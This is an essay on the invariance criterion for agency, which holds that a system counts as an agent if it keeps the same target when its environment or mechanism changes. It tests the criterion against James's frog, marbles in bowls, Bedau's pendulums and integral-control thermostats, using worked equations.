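# Keeping the Same Target When the World or the Mechanism Changes, as a Mark of Agency

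## The claim, and three kinds of change

The invariance criterion is a proposed way to tell agents apart from systems that merely settle into a condition. Many physical systems end up in the same condition from a wide range of starting points: a pendulum comes to hang straight down, and a hot drink cools to room temperature. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, such a condition is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin of attraction. People, animals and some machines also reach the same condition repeatedly, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers want to know what distinguishes them from a pendulum. According to the invariance criterion, altering a system's surroundings or parts reveals the difference, because an attractor then moves or vanishes, while an agent still reaches its original target by doing something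 else.

The American psychologist William James described the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), long before it was named. In his example, iron filings fly to a magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never travel round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. James also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising from the bottom of a pail of water get trapped under the base of an upturned jar full of water, though a short dip towards the rim would free them. A frog that needs air swims up and hits the same glass, but it searches until it finds the rim and gets out.

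James concluded that inorganic materials reach a different end each time the conditions change, whereas with intelligent agents, "altering the conditions changes the activity displayed, but not the end reached". He attributed this difference to the idea of the end, which helps determine how Romeo and the frog move.

James also described a case in which the experimenter alters the animal instead of its surroundings. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes thought that this ruled out mere machinery. They argued that if the irritated skin simply triggered the right leg, the stump would move uselessly and the left leg would stay still. James added that the stump does sometimes move uselessly, and he declined to say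 whether their inference was sound. The case is a problem for anyone who wants a mark of mind, because such a frog has little more than a spinal cord, and James compared the regularity of its wiping movements to that of a jumping-jack.

Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, gave the idea a more mechanical form in 2020. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin, and still tends toward the same targets when something perturbs it on the way. The definition applies to a physically closed system that includes both the thing doing the work and the thing it works on, and it doesn't require a mind or a separate optimizer.

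One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising $(x^2-2)^2$. It starts from a guess and repeatedly steps downhill, replacing $x$ with $x - 4\eta x(x^2-2)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If someone overwrites $x$ mid-run, the program carries on from the new number and still arrives at $\sqrt 2$. Flint counts every number the computer can represent as a possible start, which is too broad, because some starts don't lead to $\sqrt 2$. A slightly negative start leads to $-\sqrt 2$, and a start at exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, any start above about 7.2 makes the estimate grow in magnitude at each step.

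A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system under this definition, because it rolls back after a push. Flint accepts this and puts the ball at the weak end of a scale. A ball paired with a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom can cope with a barrier across the slope that would have stopped the ball alone. Moving billiard balls do not count, because a nudge to one of them makes the whole table come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite does not count either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in.

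Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, reviewed Flint's definition for the *2020 Review*, in which users of the forum LessWrong reassess old posts. She objected that the clause about perturbations adds nothing. By the definition of a basin, a perturbed system will reach the attractor if it is still inside the basin and won't if it has been knocked out. Without the clause, Flint has defined an attractor, which is an existing mathematical concept. Kosoy thought the definition was missing learning. She wrote that an agent can steer a whole class of worlds to an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. A definition that omits this ability forces anyone worried about dangerous optimization to group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI.

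The objection is correct for a push to the ball, but less clearly correct for the barrier. A barrier changes how the ball moves, so we can't predict from the old valley's basin what will happen in the new valley.

### What someone alters

Three kinds of alteration need separate names.

- A **change of state** moves the system to a different point and leaves its rules of motion alone. Pushing the ball and overwriting $x$ are changes of state, and so is carrying the frog to the other side of the pail.
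- A **change of environment** alters the surroundings, and with them the rules of motion: the card, the wall, the upturned jar.
- A **change of mechanism** alters the system's own parts. The amputated foot belongs here. So does an observation by the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, which James also reports: a brainless frog with one leg sewn up still turns over from its back to its belly, though it needs quite different movements to do so.

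Kosoy's point shows that withstanding changes of state isn't enough to identify an agent, because anything with an attractor, such as a pendulum, withstands some of them. The invariance criterion concerns the other two kinds of change.

A system can also tolerate one of these two kinds of change without tolerating the other. Flint's robot that moves a vase can deal with a displaced vase or an obstacle, but a single flipped bit in a critical part of its code may disable it. A tree cut off at the base will put up a new trunk, and Flint knew of no machine that could recover from anything like that. One commenter was at first inclined to treat the robot's tolerance of changes to what it works on, combined with its fragility to changes in itself, as the mark of an optimizer. The commenter reconsidered because a well-built AI system ought to survive the loss of a server. The criterion conflicts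 with the natural way to find the engine in a system, which is to break parts until the work stops. If a system fully meets the criterion under changes of mechanism, this method will not find any part that stops the work when broken.

How a change is classified also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The foot is part of the mechanism if the system is the whole frog, but part of the environment if the system is only the spinal cord. Flint's closed whole includes everything, so a barrier in the valley is another arrangement of the matter inside it. Every alteration is then a change of state, and Kosoy's objection applies to all of them.

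*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives a physical reason why the boundary between agent and environment matters. It describes goal-directed behaviour as bringing many starting conditions to one end, as when a football team gets the ball into the net from anywhere on the pitch. The information about where the ball began must then pass into degrees of freedom outside the agent. Widening the boundary to include them removes the convergence, so the same physical system may be goal-directed or not depending on what one defines as the agent. The skin of a frog or the chassis of a walking robot is an obvious place to draw the boundary, but it is still a choice, and the distinction between environment and mechanism depends on it.

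### The criterion in symbols

Write $x$ for the state of the system and $p$ for everything that stays fixed while the state moves: the slope of the valley, the position of the card, the number of feet. The rules of motion are then a family,

$$x' = f(x; p),$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which the state changes. A change of state alters $x$. Changes of environment and of mechanism both alter $p$, and one can split $p$ into two parts, $e$ and $m$, to keep them apart. Let $x^*(p)$ be the endpoint that the system reaches from some region of starts $B$. Let $T$ be the target, a set of states, and $P$ a range of values of $p$. The criterion is

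$$x^*(p) \in T \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

Altering the system mid-run means switching $p$ at some moment, and the system then continues from whatever state it has reached. So $B$ has to include the states the system could be in when $p$ switches.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters most. "For every $p$ there is a set that the system moves to" is a statement about attractors, and it is true of many uninteresting systems. The invariance criterion is "There is one set that the system moves to for every $p$." The square-root program meets the first condition but not the second. If $p$ replaces the 2 in its code, the program settles on $\sqrt p$ for every positive $p$, so changing the constant from 2 to 3 moves the endpoint from 1.414 to 1.732.

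Mathematicians have a term, structural stability, for dynamics that keep their overall pattern under small changes to the rules, up to some bending and stretching. It is easy to mistake this for what James saw in the frog. Structural stability guarantees that the attractor survives. It leaves the attractor free to slide. How far it slides follows from the fact that nothing moves at an endpoint, so that $f(x^*(p); p) = 0$. With a single state variable, differentiating gives

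$$\frac{dx^*}{dp} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial p}{\partial f/\partial x},$$

which is zero only if $p$ has no first-order effect on the motion at the endpoint. For the program it comes to $1/(2\sqrt p)$, or about 0.35 at $p = 2$. Raise the constant by 0.1, and the answer moves by about 0.035.

Any attractor that shifts will pass the test if the description of the target may shift with it. If the program's target is described as "the square root of whatever constant the code contains", the endpoint always matches it, even when the constant changes. If the filings' target is described as "as near to the magnet as a straight line allows", they reach it with or without the card. The tester therefore has to fix $T$ beforehand, in words that do not mention $p$.

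The tester also has to fix $P$. If $P$ contains every possible alteration, no system passes, since even the frog drowns if the rim of the jar is sealed. If $P$ is tiny, almost every system passes, because real targets have some width and an endpoint that moves smoothly will stay inside them under small enough changes. For example, if any answer between 1.40 and 1.43 will do, the square-root program stays on target for every constant from 1.96 to about 2.04. So the claim that a system keeps its target under changes of environment and mechanism has almost no content until the target and the range of changes are specified.

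The criterion therefore doesn't put all systems in a single order. The ball with the robot ranks above the ball alone, because it withstands everything the ball withstands and barriers too. But a tree and a robot can't be ranked this way, because each withstands some disturbances that the other doesn't. Flint suggests measuring robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system and by the size of the disturbance it absorbs. But the number of dimensions depends on how one describes the system, and anyone can raise it by adding irrelevant variables to the description.

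### Staying put without doing anything

A rock bolted to the floor stays in the same place after someone repaints the room, turns off the heating or chips a corner off the rock, so it passes the criterion as it stands so far for a wide range of $p$. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives a harder case. Any system with inputs and outputs can be explained as if it had a goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. It would be hard to find a target that holds up better. The paper concludes that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a frame of reference, such as how useful the description is to somebody, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

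The rocks do go out if the criterion carries one more condition. An alteration counts only if it would have defeated the outcome had the system gone on doing what it did before. The jar would have defeated a frog that went on swimming upwards, and the amputation would have defeated any frog that could wipe only with its right foot. A coat of paint defeats nothing. When the outcome survives an alteration that does count, it survives because the system did something different, and this is compensation. Everything else is passive insensitivity. The square-root program has an example of that too, in its step size. Change $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 and the answer is still $\sqrt 2$, but only because the slope is zero at the same points whatever the step size. Nothing in the program made up for the change. (Above $\eta = 1/8$ it stops settling there at all.)

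In symbols, split the state into $y$, the part that the target concerns, and $z$, what the system does about it. Take a boat in a crosswind, with $y$ the distance off course, $z$ the sideways push from the rudder and $p$ the push from the wind, and suppose that

$$y' = p - y + z, \qquad z' = -y,$$

so that the rudder keeps moving for as long as the boat is off course. In a calm, both settle at zero. In a wind of strength 3, the boat still comes back to $y = 0$, and the rudder ends at $z = -3$. Now lock the rudder at its old setting of zero and let the same wind blow. The boat settles 3 units off course. This is the test for compensation: hold what the system does at its earlier value, and see whether the target is lost.

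So the endpoint has moved, but only within the target, which is the set of all states with $y = 0$ and any value of $z$. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated patterns, uses "free variables" for dimensions along which a system can change while remaining in its attractor. A system with a single point as its target and no free variables has no dimension along which its endpoint can shift to compensate.

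By the locking test, the bolt compensates. When someone leans on the rock, the bolt stretches very slightly until its tension matches the push, and if the tension were locked at its old value, the rock would slide away. The rock does move, though, by the force divided by the bolt's stiffness, so it moves further under a harder push, whereas the boat comes all the way back in any wind that its rudder can match. This difference is real, but it can't fully distinguish rocks from agents, because plenty of living things hold their targets only roughly and drift further under a heavier load.

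### Optimizer, goal-directed system, agent

The people in this discussion are not all defining the same thing. James took the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means to be the mark of mind. Flint was defining optimization and says that optimizing systems are a wider class than agents. In Flint's view, a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Kosoy was defining agents, and her requirement that they learn is stronger than anything in the formula above, because $P$ could be a range of conditions that a designer foresaw and provided for one by one.

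Goal-directedness is a different notion. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, treats a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, roughly an attractor of a system that a continuing flow of energy keeps from running down. From this he derives the marks of goal-directedness that earlier writers had listed, including plasticity (reaching the same outcome from different starts or by different routes) and persistence (adjusting to disturbances to stay on course). The "far from equilibrium" condition is meant to exclude the ball in the bowl, and whether it is the right way to do so is disputed.

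*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which only an organization that maintains the conditions of its own existence is goal-directed. A target imposed by a designer is not enough, so an autopilot that obeyed the boat's two equations would meet the invariance criterion but have no goal in this sense. The paper also distinguishes compensation from anticipation. A system can offset disturbances and return to the attractor that sustains it while only restoring what it has lost. The rudder only compensates, since it moves only after the boat is off course.

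There are two other alternatives to invariance. One is Flint's retargetability, which is how easily a small change gives a system a new target. It matters most for heating controllers. The other is a causal definition of agents that comes from work on trained software. The invariance criterion as stated here is a claim about agents, so a tree, a reflex or a heating system that satisfies it is a problem for the criterion if we are sure it is not an agent. The same case is not a problem for Flint's definition, which was never meant to pick out agents.

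## A marble in a bowl

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is the stock example of something that reaches the same end again and again without aiming at it, and it is simple enough to work out in full. Let $x$ be the marble's sideways distance from the centre, and let its energy at each position be

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 - Fx.$$

The number $k$ measures how steep the sides are. $F$ is a steady sideways push, such as the one that results from propping up one edge of the bowl. With plenty of friction (honey in the bowl, say) the marble's speed is proportional to the downhill force. In suitable units,

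$$x' = -\frac{dV}{dx} = F - kx,$$

and the marble stops where this is zero, at $x^* = F/k$. With less friction it overshoots and rolls back a few times, then stops at the same place.

In a level bowl, $F = 0$. If $k = 2$, the marble stops at 0 wherever it starts. If someone pushes it out to 1, which is a change of state, it is 0.14 from the centre after one unit of time and 0.02 after two. Tilting the bowl so that $F = 1$ moves the stopping point to 0.5, and the marble returns there after a push just as reliably as it returned to 0. Steepening the tilted bowl to $k = 4$ moves the stopping point to 0.25. All three bowls have an attractor, but in different places.

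Tilting the bowl changes the environment. Steepening its sides changes the mechanism if the system includes the bowl, and the environment if the system is only the marble. The marble ends up in a new place either way.

The formula for how far an endpoint slides, $dx^*/dp = -(\partial f/\partial p)/(\partial f/\partial x)$, gives the size of these shifts. For the marble, $\partial f/\partial x = -k$, $\partial f/\partial F = 1$ and $\partial f/\partial k = -x$. Hence $dx^*/dF = 1/k$ and $dx^*/dk = -F/k^2$. At $k = 2$ and $F = 1$ these come to 0.5 and −0.25. Raising $k$ by 0.1 should then move the marble about 0.025 towards the centre, and it does move from 0.5 to 0.476. (The formula is only good for small changes. For a doubling of $k$ it predicts an endpoint of 0, when the true one is 0.25.)

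If $F = 0$, then $dx^*/dk = 0$, so steepening an untilted bowl does not move the marble's endpoint. Some other changes leave the endpoint where it was even when the bowl is tilted. In a real bowl whose floor rises as $ax^2/2$, with a slight tilt of slope $\theta$, gravity determines both the push and the steepness: $k = mga$ and $F = mg\theta$, where $m$ is the marble's mass and $g$ is the strength of gravity. The endpoint is $\theta/a$, which doesn't depend on $m$ or $g$, so a heavier marble would stop in the same place, and so would the same marble on the Moon. The condition about compensation is meant to exclude this passive insensitivity, since none of these changes would have kept the marble from its endpoint.

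Steep bowls are harder for the criterion to rule out. With $k = 1000$, a tilt of $F = 1$ shifts the marble by 0.001. If the tester accepts anything within a distance $w$ of the centre, the marble stays on target for every tilt up to $kw$. With $w = 0.1$, that limit is 0.2 for the bowl with $k = 2$ and 100 for the bowl with $k = 1000$. So for any tolerance above zero and any limited range of tilts, some bowl is steep enough to pass. The marble then differs from an agent only in degree, unless the tester insists on an exact target, which few animals would hit.

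Under the locking test, the marble even compensates partially, just as the bolted rock does. In a bowl with a tilt of 1, the wall pushes back on the settled marble with a force of exactly 1 whether $k$ is 2, 4 or 1000, but only because the marble is off centre.

### "The lowest point"

Someone could reply that the marble's target was always the lowest point, not the centre. At $k = 2$ and $F = 1$ the lowest point is at 0.5, and the marble stops there. However someone reshapes the bowl, the marble still reaches the lowest point as long as the bowl is smooth and has a single hollow.

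The phrase "the lowest point" doesn't mention the tilt or the steepness, so it seems to obey the rule that the tester must fix the target in words that do not mention $p$. A stricter rule that banned every phrase that picks out different places in different conditions would also ban "wherever the grubs are" as a woodpecker's target, yet nobody thinks that a woodpecker's goal changes when the grubs are in another tree.

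Suppose someone builds a ridge across the floor of the bowl, so that the energy becomes $V(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 - 0.5x$. The bowl now has a shallow hollow at $x = -0.93$, with an energy of −0.52, and a deep one at $x = 1.06$, with an energy of −1.51. The top of the ridge between them has an energy of 0.03. A marble released at $x = -1.2$ has an energy of −0.21, so it cannot get over the ridge, however little friction there is. It settles in the shallow hollow and stays there, about two units from the lowest point. James's filings are stuck against the card in the same way.

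The defender can redefine the target again, as "a spot lower than everything immediately around it". The marble reaches such a spot in every bowl, with or without ridges, because that is what a stable resting place for a marble is. No alteration could make it miss this target, whereas a woodpecker can miss the grubs. So a description of a target is worth testing only if the system could fail to reach it under some alteration in the tester's range. "The lowest point" meets that standard, and the marble fails the test when a ridge stops it short.

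*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* leaves the choice of description to the observer, who can ascribe a goal whenever many starting conditions lead to a few final ones. The goal is whatever final values the variables take. Its example is a gas in two chambers with a door between them, where a tiny doorkeeper (Maxwell's demon, from a thought experiment in physics) lets molecules through in one direction only, so all the gas ends up in the left chamber. An observer who ignores the doorkeeper can say that the gas wants to shrink, and will predict its behavior correctly. But if the doorkeeper doesn't work on weekends, the prediction fails on those days. An observer may ascribe any goal, but has to weigh the simplicity of the description against the errors it leads to.

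By that standard, we gain little by giving the marble a goal. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) considers a similar story about a damped pendulum, one that friction gradually stops. In this story, the pendulum desires to come to rest and believes that swinging less and less is the most rational way to get there. The story is silly, but it predicts what happens. "It seeks the lowest point" also predicts what a marble does in a smooth bowl. But "it rolls downhill until it stops" predicts the same thing, is just as short, and remains true when a ridge keeps the marble from the lowest point.

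With living things an experiment can sometimes decide between two descriptions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the course of the day, and in doing so they keep both the light and the oxygen around them fairly constant. In a pond these normally go together. Artificial lamps separate them, and Wright concluded that the plankton's goal is constant light, while the function of the behaviour is constant oxygen. (Okasha doubts the biology and thinks that avoiding predators is a likelier benefit.)

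Tilting the bowl likewise distinguishes "the centre" from "the lowest point" as descriptions of the marble's target, and the ridge distinguishes "the lowest point" from "the nearest hollow". Such experiments rule out some descriptions but may leave more than one. Okasha objects to behavioural definitions in general because what a process does heavily underdetermines which goal, if any, it is directed at.

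### Nagel's two marks, and a third

Philosophers have tried to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes the marble since at least the middle of the twentieth century. The best known attempt is by Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures he published in 1977. According to Okasha, Nagel sorted theories of goal-directedness into three kinds. One kind holds that goal-directedness requires a mind that represents the goal. Nagel thought this too narrow, since we ascribe goals to organisms without intentions and to some machines.

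Another theory, from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, is that a process has a goal if an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it to its endpoint. This excludes the marble. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal, and that we recognise goal-directed behaviour without ever seeing a program. Okasha doesn't accept the second objection, because how we recognise a thing needn't be what makes it that thing. But he also doubts Mayr's theory, because he thinks the activity of genes depends so much on their surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor.

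Nagel preferred the theory that goal-directedness comes from how a system's parts are organised and shows in its behaviour. He identified it by two marks, plasticity and persistence, which Heylighen later derived from attractors. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water when you drink a lot, and the muscles release more into the blood when you sweat.

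The marble has both marks, since it reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Nagel conceded that these marks belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and that a concept covering all of those would be superfluous. So he borrowed a third mark from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within limits any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. For a marble in a given bowl, the wall's push is $-kx$, so the marble's position determines the push. Kidneys could in principle work at any rate whatever the state of the blood, but the arrangement of the body links the two.

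### Bedau's pendulums

In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau argued in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no repair of this kind works. He called the difficulty of excluding marbles and pendulums the equilibrium problem, and he began by arguing against two ways of avoiding it.

The most direct response is to accept that marbles have goals. This empties the concept of a goal, and it also has an odd result for things that break, because a faulty regulator would count as aiming at whatever wrong value its fault leads it to.

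On another view, a system has a goal only relative to some human interest in it. Bedau replies that goals would then not exist without humans, that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that our caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

He then works through six versions of Nagel's third mark, which he labels S1 to S6. The simplest, S1, requires at least two independent variables of any kind. That excludes an idealised marble, but it admits a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, or one hung beneath a balloon, so that the strength of gravity on the bob varies slightly with altitude. Neither is any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Such cases are common, since most real pendulums are subject to changes in air resistance or length that have nothing to do with gravity.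 Bedau adds the examples of a bowl rocking on a pond and a marble that melts.

Perhaps the variables that matter are the ones that do the restoring. S2 requires two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles provide these for the blood, but the rubber and balloon pendulums lack them. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob swinging above a magnet, which meets the requirement because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.

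S3 also requires the restoring forces to be coordinated, which gravity and magnetism are not. But kidneys and muscles are not coordinated either, since each responds to the concentration of water in the blood and not to the other. S3 therefore excludes the regulation of water in the blood as well as the magnetic pendulum.

S4 instead requires the forces that disturb the system to be independent of those that restore it. All the pendulums fail this condition because their disturbing and restoring forces balance. But persistence is the balancing of disturbances, so every goal-directed system that works properly fails it too.

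Nagel's later amendment, S5, makes an exception for balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the governor that regulates a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. The balance depended on how the parts were connected, and no law of nature would produce it without that connection. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, nothing restores the marble, so its balance also depended on how the parts were arranged.

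The last condition, S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal link between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing a pendulum whose steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. This pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one, and the whole device sits in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are indirect enough to satisfy S6, but the device is still only a pendulum.

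### Value as the missing ingredient

Bedau concludes that the difference lies in value rather than complexity. On his account, nobody benefits when a marble or pendulum returns to where it was, but the woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed.

To support this, he adds a beneficiary to the marble and changes nothing else. In one example, a creature's sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity, and it stays upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. Many crustaceans and molluscs have something close to this, a small grain in a fluid-filled sac. In another example, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but it now has a function and is part of a system that has goals.

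Bedau means "value" fairly strictly. Something is good for $Y$ only if $Y$ has interests of its own, whatever third parties may think, and the thing promotes them. Water is good for a plant, but the water that keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau adds in a note that value is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and that strictly even the necessity claim needs loosening, because it can be enough that a suitable person intended or believed the behaviour to be valuable.

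Bedau claims that the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system, and his examples don't require it to have a goal of its own. If gaining a beneficiary did give the marble its own goal, no test of how things move could be right, and the invariance criterion would fail along with S1 to S6. But the criterion can be applied to the whole creature, which shifts its weight and stays upright when the ground tilts. It can do this only because the marble rolls off centre. A marble that held its place under every tilt would be useless as an organ of balance, and useless to the people with the unstable surface. The criterion can therefore attribute a target to the creature and none to the marble.

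Bedau considers the reply that the larger system is what matters. He answers that a marble-like system could also be part of a complicated solar system, with planets, rings and comets, and nothing in it would have a goal. This counts against the idea that complexity is enough, but not against the idea that the larger system must keep a target when someone alters the system, since a solar system doesn't put its planets back in their old orbits.

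The value account also has trouble with behaviour that does harm. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel would have classed an insect's flight towards a light as goal-directed. When the light is a candle flame, the insect gets no benefit from arriving. Bedau could say that the benefit comes from the general habit and not from this flight, but then he would need a history of past benefits to decide what the insect is doing now.

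### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen excludes the marble on physical grounds, by counting only attractors far from equilibrium as goals. In the level bowl with $k = 2$, a marble that starts at $x = 1$ loses one unit of energy as heat while it settles, and can then stay at the bottom indefinitely without using any more. An animal must keep using energy to stay alive. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes death as the only true equilibrium for a living organism.

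This condition separates the marble from the woodpecker without counting variables, but it still admits many things that nobody would call goal-directed. Bedau's bathtub whirlpool lasts only while water flows through it. A ping-pong ball hovering in the upward jet of a hair dryer needs a constant supply of energy, and it returns to its place after a nudge. A layer of liquid between a hot plate and a cold one even seems to oppose the temperature difference. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* cites a thermodynamic principle that systems oppose a gradient more strongly as it drives them further from equilibrium, and once the temperature difference is large enough, the liquid does begin to circulate, which carries heat across faster.

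Heylighen can answer that a hovering ball doesn't maintain itself. He thinks that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to arise in complex networks of chemical reactions and produce "organizations" that keep themselves going. Self-maintenance is a stronger requirement than distance from equilibrium, and his answer depends mostly on it. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also explicitly requires more than distance from equilibrium. It argues that goals come in degrees and arise when a far-from-equilibrium system uses reliable information about its environment to control its own survival. The far-from-equilibrium condition is also hard to apply to simulated patterns like those in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, whose rules don't include energy.

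Heylighen's view and the invariance criterion also give different answers because they concern different kinds of change. He says that a system automatically compensates for disturbances as long as it stays in the same basin of attraction. A basin belongs to one fixed set of rules, so these disturbances are changes of state, and the marble compensates for those too. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* is closer to James, since it defines goals as states that a system tries to reach and keep despite obstacles as well as perturbations.

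The disagreement is plainest in Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, which describes a research project that Heylighen led in Brussels with Tomas Veloz. *ORIGO* treats a network of reactions as goal-directed at maintaining itself from the moment it exists, even if the slightest disturbance would make it collapse. Resilience comes later and makes the goal-directedness last. By the invariance criterion, such a fragile network has no goal yet. The hovering ball is far from equilibrium, but it also fails the invariance criterion as a holder of a fixed position, because it hovers higher when someone turns up the hair dryer.

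### Does invariance do better than S1 to S6?

The test does better against the pendulums. Bedau shows that a pendulum is persistent by letting gusts of wind knock it about, but a passing gust changes only the pendulum's state. Under a steady sideways pull of a tenth of the bob's weight, an ordinary pendulum hangs 5.7 degrees off the vertical for as long as the pull lasts. The rubber-band pendulum hangs at the same angle, since the angle does not depend on length. The balloon pendulum hangs slightly further out at high altitude, where gravity is weaker. The magnet works like a steeper bowl and brings the bob only part of the way back. The contraption has more parts, but none of them cancels the pull, so it is displaced too. This one test excludes them all without requiring anyone to count variables or decide what "simple and direct" means.

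The invariance criterion also treats the shattered bowl differently from S5. Nagel counted the governor's failure when unhitched as a sign of goal-directedness, because it showed that the balance came from the machine's own structure. Under the criterion, such a failure counts against a system, because the system loses its target when its mechanism changes. This removes Bedau's counterexample, because the marble loses its target when the bowl shatters. The governor's failure counts against it too, though unhitching it altogether may be more damage than any fair range $P$ should include.

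The blood is more of a problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that the kidneys and the muscles each respond in proportion to $w$, the departure of the blood's water from its normal level. With strengths $a$ and $b$, and a steady disturbance $F$ such as a hot climate,

$$w' = F - (a + b)\,w.$$

This is the marble's equation with $k = a + b$. If $a = b = 1$ and $F = 1$, the blood settles 0.5 away from normal, and if the muscles stop contributing, it settles 1 away. For small swings, the magnetic pendulum has the same equation, with gravity as $a$ and the magnet as $b$, which fits Bedau's remark that kidneys and muscles are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism.

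If the body really works this way, it ranks above the marble on this criterion only because its response is steeper. To distinguish them more firmly, the tester would have to find that the body's response keeps growing until the departure is gone, like that of the boat's rudder. Nagel's description, in which the water hovers near 90 per cent, doesn't settle whether it does.

A marble can also meet the criterion when it shouldn't. Suppose its bowl is mounted in gimbals, the pivoted rings that keep a ship's compass level. When the deck tilts, the bowl swings on its pivots and stays level, so the marble stays at the centre. If the pivots are locked, the same tilt moves the marble to $F/k$. With the pivots free, the marble and bowl keep an exact target, fixed in advance, through a change that would otherwise have moved the marble off it, and they do so by moving differently. They therefore satisfy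 every clause of the criterion, including compensation, even though a bowl in gimbals is just a pendulum with a marble in it.

Widening $P$ to include steady sideways pulls as well as tilts would make the marble fail, because gimbals don't protect it from pulls. This is a reasonable response, but the defenders of S1 to S6 kept doing the same thing, adding a requirement each time a pendulum met the existing ones. A tester who widens $P$ until the gimbals fail has chosen the test to produce that verdict. The criterion would be better supported if there were some reason, independent of the marble, for saying which alterations a system with that target ought to withstand.

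Okasha also thinks a definition should explain how a process can have a goal that it never reaches, or one that no longer exists, as when a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. Neither Nagel's marks nor invariance can easily do this. Under the invariance criterion, a dry stream is just a value of $p$ at which the endpoint isn't in $T$, which doesn't identify what the salmon was heading for that year. One can appeal to what the salmon would have done if the stream had been full, but Okasha prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the endpoint and that the system compares with its actual condition. The dial setting on a heating controller is such a state, but a marble in a bowl has none, with or without gimbals.

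## Heating controllers and engine governors

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its set point, the temperature on the dial that its designers built it to hold, and turns a heater up or down to bring the two together. Some thermostats hold exactly the same temperature when the weather, the walls or the heater change, whereas a marble in a bowl slides when someone tilts the bowl. Two short equations are enough to describe how these thermostats work. So either very simple devices are agents, or the invariance criterion counts too many things as agents.

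### Two ways to heat a room

Let $T$ be the temperature of the room, $T_{out}$ the temperature outdoors and $u$ the power of the heater. Heat escapes faster the bigger the difference between inside and outside, and $k$ measures how leaky the walls are:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = -k(T - T_{out}) + u.$$

$C$ is the amount of heat that warms the room by one degree. The set point is $r = 20$.

In proportional control, the heating is proportional to the error, which is how far the room is below the set point. Take $u = 4(r - T)$, with $k = 1$ and freezing weather, $T_{out} = 0$. The room settles where the heat coming in equals the heat escaping, so $4(20 - T) = T$ and $T = 16$. It can't settle at 20, because at 20 the heater would be off. In general the room settles at

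$$T^* = \frac{k\,T_{out} + 4r}{k + 4},$$

which comes to 18 when it is 10 degrees outdoors, and to 13.3 when it is freezing and the walls are twice as leaky. This is the marble's equation again, with $k + 4$ as the steepness of the bowl. Replacing the 4 with 99 brings the room to 19.8, just as a steeper bowl keeps the marble nearer the centre.

A designer could add a fixed amount of heat, so that $u = 20 + 4(r - T)$. With $k = 1$, the room then settles at exactly 20 degrees in freezing weather. But when it is 10 degrees outdoors the room settles at 22, and with the leakier walls in freezing weather it settles at 16.7. The right amount to add depends on conditions the designer would have to know beforehand.

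Integral control finds the right amount by itself. The heating changes at a rate proportional to the error:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = K(r - T), \qquad K > 0.$$

The heating keeps rising while the room is too cold and falling while it is too warm, so the room can settle only where $r - T = 0$, which is at 20. That condition does not involve $k$, $T_{out}$, $C$ or $K$. Changing $C$ or $K$ changes how the room gets to 20. Changing $k$ or $T_{out}$ also changes the final heating, $u^* = k(r - T_{out})$, which is 20 in freezing weather, 10 when it is 10 degrees outdoors, and 40 in freezing weather with the leakier walls.

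A weak heater doesn't change the final temperature either. If the heater delivers only a fraction $b$ of the power the controller sets, $bu$ replaces $u$ in the room's equation. The second equation doesn't change, so the room still settles at 20, but the setting rises to $k(r - T_{out})/b$. At half strength, the setting is 40 instead of 20.

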